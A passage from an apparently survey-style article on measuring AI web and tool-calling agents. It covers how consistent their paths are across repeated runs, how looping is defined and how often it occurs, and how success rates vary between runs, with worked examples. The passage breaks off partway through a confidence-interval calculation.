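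Suppose the current page alone defines a state in the jacket task. Four of the five runs go from the home page to the search results, so six of the ten pairs of runs agree there and the home page scores 0.6. The search results score 1 because every run that reaches them goes on to a product page. The product page also scores 1. The method keeps only a run's last action from a state it visits twice, and all four runs last leave the product page for the basket. The featured page scores zero. The total is (5 × 0.6 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 0)/16, or about 0.69.

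This is close to the edit similarity of 0.68, but the scores for individual pages are more useful than the total because they show that the disagreement is on the home page, where a developer could look for the cause. The scores depend on how a state is defined. For the simulated shop WebShop, Ma and colleagues define a state to include the selected options and the products the agent has already opened, so a second visit to the search results can count as a new state.

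The paper compared measures by testing how well each one separated tasks that an agent usually solved from tasks it usually failed. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task has a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper's own measure averaged 0.811 across three models and three environments, compared with 0.729 for the best of the six older measures.

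None of the older measures predicted success well in every environment. The number of different action sequences scored 0.66–0.87 in ALFWorld but only 0.48–0.53 in AppWorld, the coding environment, probably because nearly every run there was unique and the count was therefore about the same for all tasks. Edit similarity scored 0.75–0.85 in AppWorld but only 0.52–0.57 in WebShop. Even the new measure scored only 0.64–0.72 in WebShop, the environment most like ordinary browsing. However, a measure could describe paths accurately without predicting success at all.

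### Search agents

The first version of Mehta's study, from February 2026, tested agents on 100 hard questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require facts from more than one document. Three models answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 3,000 runs. The agent could search for documents by keyword, retrieve one, or submit an answer. It searched only the ten paragraphs supplied with each question, two relevant and eight irrelevant, and not the web.

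| Model | Correct answers | Different action sequences in ten runs | Mean steps | Range of step counts divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.9% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 2.4 | 4.6 | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.4% | 4.2 | 4.6 | 55.0% |

The agents often took more than one path, even with three tools and ten short documents. On questions where an agent used at most two different sequences, it was right 80–92% of the time, depending on the model. Where it used six or more, it was right 25–60% of the time, but this group contained only nine questions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ten for GPT-4o. Harder questions could also cause both the variation and the mistakes. When the later, 200-question version described in the first section adjusted for difficulty, the link between variation and mistakes remained for three models, though weakly for two of them, and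 disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The February version also reports that 69% of divergence occurred at step 2, a figure that comes only from Llama. Llama's runs differed on 86 of the 100 questions. They first diverged at step 1 on one question, at step 2 on 59 and later on 26. Step 2 stands out because, if divergence were equally likely at every step, more runs would have diverged at step 1. The result doesn't hold for every model. In the later version, Llama's runs had diverged by step 2 on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

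Mehta describes step 2 as the first search query and suggests that better queries could reduce later variation. That is plausible, but the paper's example of an action sequence contains only tool names. If the wording of a query does not count as a difference, runs that differ at step 2 must have chosen different tools.

In the temperature test, Llama used 2.2 different sequences at temperature zero, with 82.8% accuracy, and 4.2 at 0.7, with 77.4% accuracy. The difference in accuracy probably came from the choice of questions, because the test at zero used 20 questions, while the figures for 0.7 are the same as those for all 100. The later version compared the same 20 questions at both temperatures, with five runs of each. Llama still used fewer sequences at zero (2.3 against 3.3), but its accuracy was 82.0% at both temperatures.

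In that later test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each followed a single sequence on every question at temperature zero, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 sequences per question.

At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro at first produced identical sequences in more than 99% of runs, which would have made it by far the most consistent model. Mehta found that this result was misleading because the service was not fully applying the temperature setting unless the request also changed a second sampling setting. With that change, Gemini averaged 3.2 different sequences.

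Longer paths went with more variation and more mistakes. On the 14 questions where Llama always followed one sequence, it averaged 3.4 steps and was right 85.7% of the time. On the 10 questions where it used at least nine sequences, it averaged 7.8 steps and was right 43% of the time. Across all questions, the correlation between the number of steps and accuracy was −0.34. Each extra step gives the agent another chance to diverge, but a hard question may also lengthen the path by requiring more searching. Banerjee and Raichura cite research on coding agents in which the link between long runs and failure largely reversed after adjusting for difficulty.

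### Tool-calling agents

The six models in Yagubyan's study made 1,140 runs across 19 tasks. One task was to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved. Others involved scheduling, calculations, or vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow."

Tool-sequence similarity is the normalised edit similarity of the tool names, averaged over all pairs of runs. Argument consistency is calculated at each step that both runs reach. It is the number of argument-value pairs, such as "recipient: Alice", that the two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either run. A score of 1 means that the arguments and their values are identical.

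| Model | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Different tool sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

Consistency averaged 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments, and every model was more consistent in its tool sequences than in its arguments. Only Llama's tool-sequence consistency clearly differed from that of the other models. The differences between models in argument consistency were small enough to be due to chance. Vague requests lowered both scores, from 0.89 to 0.79 for tool sequences and from 0.72 to 0.52 for arguments.

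Some of the gap between the two scores comes from how they are calculated. The agents had only ten tools to choose from, but a search query or an email can be worded in many ways. The argument score also compares calls by position. Suppose one run searches the emails, looks up a contact and creates an event, while another makes the same search twice and then does the rest identically. The tool-sequence similarity is 0.75, because the sequences differ by one insertion. But from the second step on, the argument score compares a search with a lookup and a lookup with an event, and both comparisons score zero. The average is 0.33, even though every call in the first run also appears in the second. Yagubyan lists this as a limitation.

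Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task by how similar their tool sequences were across runs. Those with steadier sequences were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Argument consistency had no significant link with correctness, and many differences in arguments were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters. The link between tool sequences and correctness is partly due to how correctness was defined. A run counted as correct only if it used all the required tools, so an agent that sometimes skips one will score lower on both consistency and correctness.

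Yagubyan also found that when runs differed, they first did so within the first two steps 60% of the time, and suggests checking those steps to catch unusual runs. But the easy tasks needed an average of 1.9 tool calls and the hard ones 3.0, so two steps were often most of the run.

### What carries over to browsing

The formulas can be applied to web agents, provided that the researcher states what counts as a step. The scores are much less likely to apply, because browsing tasks are longer and offer more choices. In Mehta's study, Llama averaged 4.6 steps per question, about a third as many as the Claude Sonnet 4.6 web agent took per task in Chung and colleagues' study. Mehta's documents and Yagubyan's tools also stayed the same between runs, unlike most websites.

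The ranking of models may carry over from one type of task to another better than the size of the variation. Mehta's later version also tested four models on coding tasks and measured how much their step counts varied (standard deviation divided by mean). Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied least, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, the same order as for the search questions. But the variation was far larger on the coding tasks, at 17.7% compared with 8.2% for Claude and 68.9% compared with 22.1% for Llama. Neither test involved a browser.

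Yagubyan's finding that tool order varies less than arguments needs care when applied to websites. The closest equivalent of a tool name is "click" or "type", and the argument is the particular link or text. Two runs may both click, type and click again while visiting entirely different pages. Differences in arguments may also matter more, since clicking on the wrong jacket leads to the wrong purchase. However, including arguments barely improved Ma and colleagues' predictions of success in WebShop, raising the average AUROC from 0.667 to 0.673.

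Few studies of browsing agents measure the path directly. Kang and colleagues gave their agents seven pages to visit in a fixed order, so the agents could not choose their route. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* ran its experiments three times but compared which tasks succeeded rather than how similar the paths were.

Mehta expects variation to grow quickly with the number of available actions and the length of the task, and names WebArena's simulated websites as a future test. This is reasonable but may be too pessimistic for sites where most pages offer only one sensible action, as a checkout page does.

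## How is looping measured, and how common is it?

A looping agent repeats itself without getting closer to its goal, for example by clicking a broken button again and again. "Loop depth" can mean either the number of observe, decide and act cycles in a run or the number of times the run repeats itself. "Step count" is a clearer name for the number of cycles, so "loop depth" can be reserved for the largest number of times a run performs the same action in the same page state.

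Small models often loop, and even large ones do so on hard tasks. But the figures depend heavily on what counts as a loop.

### Why step count is not enough

The step count doesn't show how an agent spent its steps. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. For three of them (Browser Use, Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7), failed tasks took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones. The paper attributes the extra steps mainly to repeated actions and unexpected pop-ups. As with Mehta's search agents, harder tasks may account for some of the gap.

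Long runs can also be productive. Operator had the highest success rate, at 61%, but took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, while the other agents took about the same number as a person. Xue and colleagues found that Operator explored websites more widely, whereas the others tended to commit to one approach and get stuck. These agents date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may waste fewer steps.

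Step limits make step counts harder to interpret. If the harness stops every run after 30 steps, an agent that would have clicked a button that does nothing for another hour gets the same step count as one that needed one more click to finish.

### When is a repeat a loop?

Returning to a page or repeating an action can be useful. In the path HSPSPR, the agent goes back to the search results to open a second jacket, which is sensible if the first one costs too much. An agent that clicks "next page" five times sees five new pages of results.

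*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts a repeat only when an agent takes the same action in the same state, because comparing pages alone would flag a return to the search results, and comparing actions alone would flag repeated clicks on "next page".

Measuring looping requires a definition of "the same state", and a page's address is usually too crude. Yu and colleagues, who tested agents in text games, described a state by details such as the agent's location, what it was carrying and which actions were available. They left out the step number and the action history, because these change at every step even when the agent is stuck. For a shopping site, a similar description might include the open page, the selected options and the contents of the basket, but not the clock or a rotating advertisement.

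Repeated states are harder to detect in screenshots. *TIDE* (2026), which measures looping in text, desktop and phone agents, uses an image model to compare screenshots and treats two as the same state if their similarity reaches 0.999. This test could miss a newly ticked box because it changes so little of the image, or count an unchanged page as new because a banner moved.

### Measuring one run in several ways

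Suppose an agent takes 12 steps to put the jacket in the basket. It searches, sorts the results, opens a jacket and chooses blue. It then clicks the basket button five times, but nothing happens because it has not chosen a size. Finally, it scrolls down, selects size M and clicks the basket button again, which works.

The loop depth is 5. The agent clicked the button six times in all, but the last click came after the state had changed.

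Yu and colleagues measure the repeated-step share. They count an action as a repeated step from the third time an agent takes it in the same state, which allows for one retry. In the example, three of the five clicks count, so the share is 3/12, or 25%.

*TIDE* defines a cycle as a stretch of a run that returns to the state where it began, or a single action that leaves the state unchanged. Its loop ratio is the share of a run's steps that belong to cycles immediately repeating an identical one. If an agent clicks the basket button five times in a row during a 12-step run and nothing changes, the first click is a cycle and the next four repeat it, so the ratio is 4/12, or 33%.

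Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, count visits to pages instead of actions. They use three measures:

- Loop frequency is the share of runs that visit any page more than once.
- Recovery rate is the share of those runs that still complete the task.
- Average maximum visits is the number of times a run visits its most-visited page, averaged over runs.

These measures can disagree completely about which runs contain a loop.

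| Measure | The 12-step run | HSPSPR |
|---|---|---|
| Loop depth | 5 | 1 |
| Repeated-step share | 25% | 0% |
| Loop ratio in *TIDE* | 33% | 0% |
| Counts towards loop frequency? | No | Yes |

The five useless clicks do not affect loop frequency because the agent never leaves the jacket's page. The detour in HSPSPR counts as a loop, although the agent opens a different jacket the second time. Counting visits works better in the game that Ziomek and colleagues studied, because every action there opens another page. On ordinary websites, much of the work happens within a page, so counting visits would miss many loops.

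### Looping on live websites and desktops

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *BrowserForge*, give the most direct figures for a browsing agent. Their agent is small, with 4 billion parameters, and works from screenshots of live websites. They sorted 100 of its runs on Online-Mind2Web by outcome:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Clicked the same point at least four times with no change to the page | 29 |
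| Went back at least three times | 22 |
| Ended with at least five scrolls in a row | 20 |
| Finished cleanly | 11 |
| Met a CAPTCHA or another access block | 9 |
| Reached the 30-step limit without any of these patterns | 8 |
| Took no action | 1 |

The top three rows total 71 runs, which the paper describes as unproductive repetition. It attributes the click loops to poor perception. The agent misses the element it is aiming for, then chooses its next action without accounting for the fact that the click had no effect.

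Only the 29 click loops are clear cases of looping, because the other two categories don't depend on the state of the page. An agent may have good reason to go back three times while comparing jackets or to scroll five times down a long page.

The 11 clean finishes also seem low compared with the agent's 33.3% success rate on the full set of tasks. The sample may contain unusually many failures, or the automatic judge may have accepted some runs that met the goal and then kept scrolling.

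Desktop agents also get stuck on clicks. *TIDE* analysed stored runs from OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and found that clicks made up 47–57% of the actions inside loops for four of five agents and 31% for the fifth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *TIDE* suggests, as Tang and colleagues do, that agents may often miss what they are trying to click.

The same model can loop at very different rates in different environments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a loop ratio of 1.4% on OSWorld but 21.6% on a set of Windows tasks, where it solved almost nothing. An agent's loop rate on one set of tasks may therefore be of little use for predicting how it will behave on others.

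### Model size and reasoning

*TIDE* also tested 17 models in WebShop, the simulated shop, on 500 tasks. These agents read text and had no screenshots to misjudge.

| Model | Loop ratio | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| Phi-4 | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 35.7% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.2% | 26.2% |
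| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.6% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 43.2% |

The paper's conclusion that larger models loop less holds within the Qwen3 family and for the two strongest models in the table. However, gpt-oss-120b had a loop ratio more than four times that of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B (2.1%).

Training a model to reason at length had no consistent effect on looping. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B looped far less than the ordinary version, while the reasoning version of Phi-4 looped far more.

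Looping was also a poor predictor of success in WebShop. Phi-4-reasoning spent over a third of its steps in loops but succeeded slightly more often than Phi-4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loop ratio rounded to 0.0, but it still failed 57% of tasks. An agent can fail in WebShop without looping if it goes straight to the wrong product and buys it.

### Large models on hard tasks

The near-zero figures for large models do not hold for every task. Ziomek and colleagues had models play a game of getting from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. The models had no browser. At each step, the model received the title of the current page, the target, a list of the pages already visited and up to 50 link titles, and it picked one link. Each game ended after 30 steps.

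In easy games, where the shortest route was three or four links, Gemini 3 Pro revisited a page 13% of the time and still won 62% of those games. In hard games, where the shortest route was seven or eight links, it revisited a page 86% of the time and won only 10% of those games.

Claude Opus 4.5 revisited a page in 92 of the 100 hard games. The paper's main text gives its win rate in those 92 games as 1%, while an appendix gives 12%. Only the 12% figure fits its overall success rate of 18%. Even if Claude won all eight games without a revisit, winning 1% of the other 92 would bring its total to only about nine wins.

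Models that loop equally often can recover at different rates. In medium games, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both revisited a page in 73% of games, but Kimi K2 won 29% of those games and Llama 17%. Agents can also return to the same page many times. In hard games, Kimi K2 visited its most-visited page an average of 6.2 times, and GPT-5 Nano 7.1 times.

Models that revisited pages more often won fewer games. Part of this correlation is an artifact of game length. A failed game lasts the full 30 steps, so the agent has more chances to revisit a page than in a game it wins in ten steps.

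Each prompt listed the pages already visited, so missing information does not explain the loops. The researchers read the reasoning from 18 games by Gemini 3 and 18 by Claude Opus 4.5. When a game contained a loop, the reasoning nearly always mentioned the repeated page. In one game, Gemini 3 moved mostly between the pages for Bawal and Rewari, two neighbouring places in India, from step 8 until the limit.

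In another game, Gemini 3 went from the Parthenon page to Athens at step 9 and again at step 15. At step 26, it described the loop in its reasoning, chose Ephesus instead, and won. Athens was number 48 in the list of links at step 9 and number 20 at step 26, so a loop detector should compare the links themselves, not their numbers.

Yu and colleagues tested the newest models in these studies, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on text games. Each model solved all 134 household tasks in ALFWorld and all 100 tasks in MapReader, a game about finding and fetching objects. They averaged between 9.5 and 13 steps of the 100 allowed. The paper doesn't report their loop rates, but runs this short leave little room for long loops. None of the five studies gives a loop rate for either model in a browser.

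### Do loops cause failure?

The main agent in *Stop Going in Circles* used Jev, a fast model that scores the available actions without writing out any reasoning. In MapReader, it solved all 36 tasks in which it never took the same action in the same state more than twice, but only 3 of the other 64.

The repeated-step share in MapReader was 83.5%, but this figure makes Jev's looping look more widespread than it was. Yu and colleagues pool the steps from all runs, so long runs count for more, and every failed run lasted 100 steps. If each run counted equally, the share would be between 54% and 57%.

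A further test shows that the loops caused some of the failures. When Jev was about to take an action for the third time in the same state, the researchers made it take its next-best action instead. This reduced repeated steps in MapReader from 5,462 to 42 and raised the success rate from 39% to 62%. But 38% of tasks still failed even with almost no repetition, so in those cases the loop was probably a symptom of Jev not knowing what to do next. When a larger language model took over for up to two actions at the same point, the success rate was at least 97% with each of the seven models tested.

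### Loops can be predictable

*TIDE* also compared how uncertain models were inside and outside loops, using action entropy, which applies the entropy formula to a model's possible next actions instead of to whole paths. Two actions with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give an entropy of about 0.14 bits, while two equally likely actions give 1 bit.

Action entropy was much lower inside loops. The paper calls this overconfidence, because the model gives nearly all of its probability to an action that is not working. Overconfidence can start a loop, but it may also result from one, because several identical clicks in the history may make another more likely.

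Low confidence may therefore be a poor warning sign for loops. Yu and colleagues tried calling the larger model whenever Jev's confidence fell below 0.15, as well as when it repeated itself. In ALFWorld, this raised calls from 230 to 399, but the agent still solved 127 of 134 tasks. The test only weakly supports *TIDE*, because Jev's confidence score is not a calibrated probability of being right.

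A looping agent can thus fail the same way every time. If in all ten runs of a task it takes the same route to a button that does nothing and clicks it until the step limit, its path determinism is perfect.

### Does loop depth vary between runs?

None of these five studies reports how much loop depth varies when an agent repeats the same task. Mehta measured variation in step counts across runs, but a longer run may contain more searching rather than more looping.

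Loop depth can vary widely between runs even when entropy inside loops is low. Suppose that after each click on a dead button, an agent has a 0.9 probability of clicking it again. Two runs at that point would make the same choice at least 81% of the time. Yet about 27% of runs would stop after at most two more clicks, while about 12% would make at least 20 more. Some runs may also never reach the button.

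A step limit would hide part of this variation, because runs that would have looped for 50 or 500 steps would all stop at the same point. To measure the rest, a researcher could run each task at least ten times and record each run's loop depth and the state where the loop occurred. The average alone would not show how much the runs differ, because an average loop depth of 3 could come from ten runs that each reached 3, or from nine runs with no repetition and one that performed the same action 21 times.

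## How much do results change from run to run?

When someone repeats a whole test, a web agent's overall success rate usually changes by only a few percentage points. Results on individual tasks are less stable. On a simulated online shop, for example, 11–19% of tasks, depending on the agent, succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The overall rate doesn't show most of this variation, so researchers also need to track each task separately.

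### Succeeding once or every time

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless the task always ends the same way.

pass@k is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer might with several drafts of a function. pass^k is closer to what a shopper needs from an agent that works alone, because a correct order on Tuesday does not undo a wrong one on Monday.

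To estimate either measure, a researcher runs the task n times and counts the successes, c:

- pass^k ≈ C(c,k) / C(n,k)
- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

C(n,k) is the number of different groups of k runs that can be chosen from n, so the formula for pass^k gives the share of those groups in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent buys the right jacket in four of five runs. Five runs contain ten groups of three, and four of these groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is 0.4. Every group contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 1. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

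Cubing the observed success rate instead would give 0.8³, or about 0.51, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. For a task that succeeds half the time, the true pass^3 is 0.125. If many researchers each ran that task three times, their estimates would average 0.25 if they cubed their success rates and 0.125 if they used the counting formula.

Averaging success rates over tasks before calculating pass^k also gives the wrong answer. The two hypothetical agents in the first section both succeed in 50% of runs. The all-or-nothing agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass^3 and pass@3 are both 50%. The coin-flip agent has an even chance on every task, so its pass^3 is 12.5% and its pass@3 is 87.5%.

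### Why the average stays steady

The coin-flip agent's success rate stays near 50% because lucky and unlucky tasks largely cancel out. On 100 tasks, its score varies like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 5 percentage points. On 1,000 tasks, this falls to 1.6 points, although each task is just as unpredictable.

If tasks succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of the overall success rate is √(Σp(1−p))/N, where p is each task's probability of success and N is the number of tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails adds nothing to the sum. A small standard deviation can therefore mean that few tasks are unstable, or just that the test has many tasks.

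*AgentLens* (2026) tested the same coding agent five times on 32 cases. The agent's quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. Yet while it passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time, it passed the other 16 in some runs and failed them in others.

*AgentPersonaBench* (2026) found the same pattern when GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each attempted 707 web tasks three times. The standard deviation of the pass rate was at most 2 points. Results on individual tasks were less consistent, with a kappa of 0.63–0.75 on web and phone-app tasks. Kappa is 0 if two runs agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. At a pass rate of 50%, these values would mean that two runs disagree on about 13–18% of tasks.

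### Simulated websites

The most detailed figures for browsing agents come from *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, which ran four agents with three models on four WebArena sites, three times each. One agent was plain, and the others each saved one kind of thing from earlier tasks to use in later ones: written workflows, short programs or general lessons. The agent that saved lessons ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the others at zero.

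The table gives the plain agent's average success rate on each site, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model | Shop (187 tasks) | Forum (106) | Shop administration (182) | GitLab (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8% (1.9) | 47.5% (0.5) | 55.7% (1.6) | 29.1% (0.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.5% (0.9) | 34.6% (4.8) | 35.9% (1.3) | 22.2% (2.2) |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 46.0% (1.4) | 44.3% (2.5) | 50.7% (1.4) | 28.2% (1.2) |

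Across all 48 combinations of agent, model and site, the standard deviation ranged from 0.5 to 4.8 points, and it was 1.4 or lower in half of them. The highest value came from the plain agent with GPT-5.4-mini on the forum, which solved 41, 38 and 31 of the 106 tasks in its three runs.

For the shop, the study also reports the share of tasks that succeeded in at least one of the three runs (an estimate of pass@3) and the share that succeeded in all three (an estimate of pass^3). The difference between them is the share of tasks that succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

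| Plain agent on the shop | At least one success | Average | Three successes | Tasks with mixed results | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.0% | 47.8% | 42.2% | 22 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.5% | 38.5% | 27.8% | 35 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 54.0% | 46.0% | 38.5% | 29 | 1.4 |

Of the three models, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest standard deviation in tasks solved per run, but it also had the most tasks whose outcome changed between runs. Its runs solved 70, 73 and 73 tasks, but on average, two runs had different outcomes on 23 tasks. Coding agents are similarly inconsistent. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 coding tasks (11.5%) succeeded in one run and failed in another.

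Most shop tasks still had the same outcome every time. If Gemini 3 Flash had the same 47.8% chance on every task, it would have solved only 11% of them in all three runs and 86% at least once. It actually solved 42% in all three runs and 54% at least once, which is much closer to the results of an agent that either always or never solves a given task.

The number of mixed tasks probably underestimates how many tasks could either succeed or fail, because three runs will miss many occasional failures. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time will succeed in all three runs 73% of the time.

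Unstable tasks can also reverse a comparison between agents. On the forum with Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent solved 51, 50 and 50 tasks in three runs, and the agent that saved workflows solved 52, 49 and 50, so both solved 151 in total. If we compare each run of one agent with each run of the other, the workflow agent wins three of the nine comparisons, loses four and ties two.

When an agent saves material between tasks, its run-to-run differences may not average out across tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent that saved lessons solved 41, 52 and 55 shop tasks in three runs, a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The standard deviation would be about 1.8 points if the 33 tasks it solved in some runs but not others had varied independently. A bad lesson from an early task may have lowered the score for the rest of a run. However, this is the most extreme of twelve cases on the shop, so it could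 be chance.

Token use can vary between runs even when the number of solved tasks barely changes. In three runs, the workflow agent with GPT-5.4-mini solved 32, 32 and 30 forum tasks, but used an average of 77,100, 94,400 and 69,800 tokens per task.

Customers would probably see somewhat more variation than these figures suggest, because the researchers reran a task when they noticed that a network problem or browser crash had caused it to fail. For a customer, the same problem would mean a failed order.

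### Large swings on long tasks

In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested browser agents on much longer jobs. They installed 23 real business programs, such as accounting and customer-management software, and wrote 106 tasks that usually take more than 100 steps. Each task has weighted checkpoints, so an agent gets partial credit for the parts it completes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted a task about an employee grievance three times and earned 0, 6 and 19 of the 28 available points. On a task about an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro failed consistently, scoring 0.10 all three times.

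The researchers restored the software to the same state before every run, so leftover data cannot explain the differences between runs. They attribute these differences to early choices, such as which program to open first or whether to retry a failed action. An agent that uses 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may not have enough left to finish the task. In its best run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got stuck on the ticketing software but still completed other parts of the task that did not depend on it.

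Shi and colleagues chose these tasks as illustrations, so these examples do not show how common such swings are. The results for four models across the whole test are a better guide. Their best score from three attempts was about 8 points higher than their score from one. If scores on a task followed a bell curve, this gap would imply a standard deviation of about 9 points for a typical task, so swings of 60 or 70 points are probably unusual. The paper calls its measure pass@k, but the measure averages the best partial scores, so these results are not comparable with the shares of solved tasks above.

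Partial credit makes this variation visible. The best agents fully completed only four of 106 tasks (3.8%). If only complete success had counted, the agents would have failed almost every task in almost every run and looked very consistent.

### A desktop agent that rarely varied

The steadiest results come from a stronger model on shorter tasks. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, the set of desktop tasks mentioned in the previous section. The agent worked from screenshots of a Linux desktop. (Other repeated-run experiments on OSWorld tested ways to make agents more reliable, and a later section covers them.)

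The average score, including partial credit, was 90.82%, with a standard deviation of 1.79 points. On 48 of the 50 tasks, the agent's score was identical in all five runs. It fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. This gives a pass^5 (tasks solved in every run) of 84%, a pass@5 (tasks solved at least once) of 88% and an average success rate of 87.2%.

Four of the five runs had the same average score, 91.62%, and the other scored 87.62%. The whole standard deviation comes from two tasks that failed in that one run. This standard deviation is about twice as large as GPT-5.4-mini's on the WebArena shop, even though only 4% of tasks had mixed results in this test, compared with 19% on the shop. Each task counts for 2 points in this 50-task test but only about half a point in the shop's 187-task test.

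Aggarwal and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a faster connection between the agent and the desktop, which cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from the usual two or three seconds to less than 0.03 seconds. The average score barely changed, at 90.42%, and the standard deviation was again 1.79. But the number of tasks that the agent solved in some runs and not others rose from two to five. One likely reason is that some screenshots arrived before the program had responded. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and had to request another. The increase could also be due to chance.

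The agent's steps varied more from run to run than its results did. The researchers counted action batches, each made up of one or more actions that the agent sends together, such as clicking a box, typing and pressing Enter. The average was 5.86 batches per task and hardly changed between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.06. For individual tasks, however, the median difference between the longest and shortest runs was one batch, or two with the faster connection.

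In five runs of one spreadsheet task, tidying a list of film titles, the agent used 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches and got full marks each time. In the longest run, it entered formulas separately for successive rows, which took 97 seconds. In the shortest, it filled the whole column with one formula, which took 40 seconds. These counts do not measure how often the actions themselves differed.

### Live websites

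The one direct test on live websites found little variation between runs. Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONATRAIL*, tested agents that use a person's browsing history to carry out vague requests, such as finding a book in the genre the person usually enjoys. They repeated the test three times with two models at temperature zero, and the standard deviations were within 1.4 points.

This was enough for the paper's purpose, which was to check that the differences between memory methods were larger than the noise. With Qwen3.6-27B, for example, the paper's own method succeeded on 53.6% of one group of tasks and the next best on 46.5%. The check is less informative about individual tasks, because an average over many tasks can be stable even when each outcome is random. The full benchmark has 2,524 requests, and the average success rate over 1,500 tasks would have a standard deviation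 of only 1.3 points even if each task's outcome were a coin flip.

The test also leaves out some of the instability of real websites. Before each round, Yang and colleagues replay the recorded solution to every task. If the replay fails, a language model checks whether the task can still be done another way, and they remove the task if it can't. This is a sensible way to keep the test fair, but it excludes some failures that a customer could face after a shop redesigns its checkout.

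### Why these results do not show a trend

GPT-6 Astra is much newer than the models in the WebArena study, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that agents have become more consistent.

The OSWorld tasks took Astra about six action batches each, while most tasks in *SaaS-Bench* take over 100 steps, which gives an agent many more chances to go wrong. Astra also solved nearly all of the OSWorld tasks, which limits how much its results can vary. If an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks in each of two runs, at least 80% of the tasks must succeed both times, so its results can vary less than those of an agent that succeeds on half. Agents that complete almost nothing have little room to vary either. Astra scored 68% at the same reasoning setting on OSWorld2, a harder set of desktop tasks, so repeated runs there would be a better test of its consistency.

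Newer models can also be unstable on individual tasks, as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were in *AgentPersonaBench*. Some of the variation between their runs may have come from the language model that judged the answers. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that make programs run faster, separated variation in judging from variation in the agents' work by judging the same finished programs again. Differences in judging accounted for about a third of the variance between runs, although this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on three runs per model.

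To find out whether newer models are more consistent, researchers would need to run old and new ones on the same tasks, with the same harness, scoring and number of runs. They would also need to compare models with similar success rates, or at least account for the difference.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Run-to-run variation matters more when the difference a researcher wants to detect is small. In three runs on the WebArena shop with Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent scored 47.59%, 49.73% and 45.99%, and the agent that saved short programs scored 43.32%, 45.45% and 45.45%. The plain agent leads by 3.0 points on average (47.77% against 44.74%), but its own scores varied by 3.7 points.

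A 95% confidence interval shows how much of this lead could be luck. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true difference in 95% of experiments. Here the calculation has three steps:

1. The standard deviations are 1.88 and 1.23 points.
2. The standard error of the difference is √(1.88²/3 + 1.23²/3), or 1.30 points.
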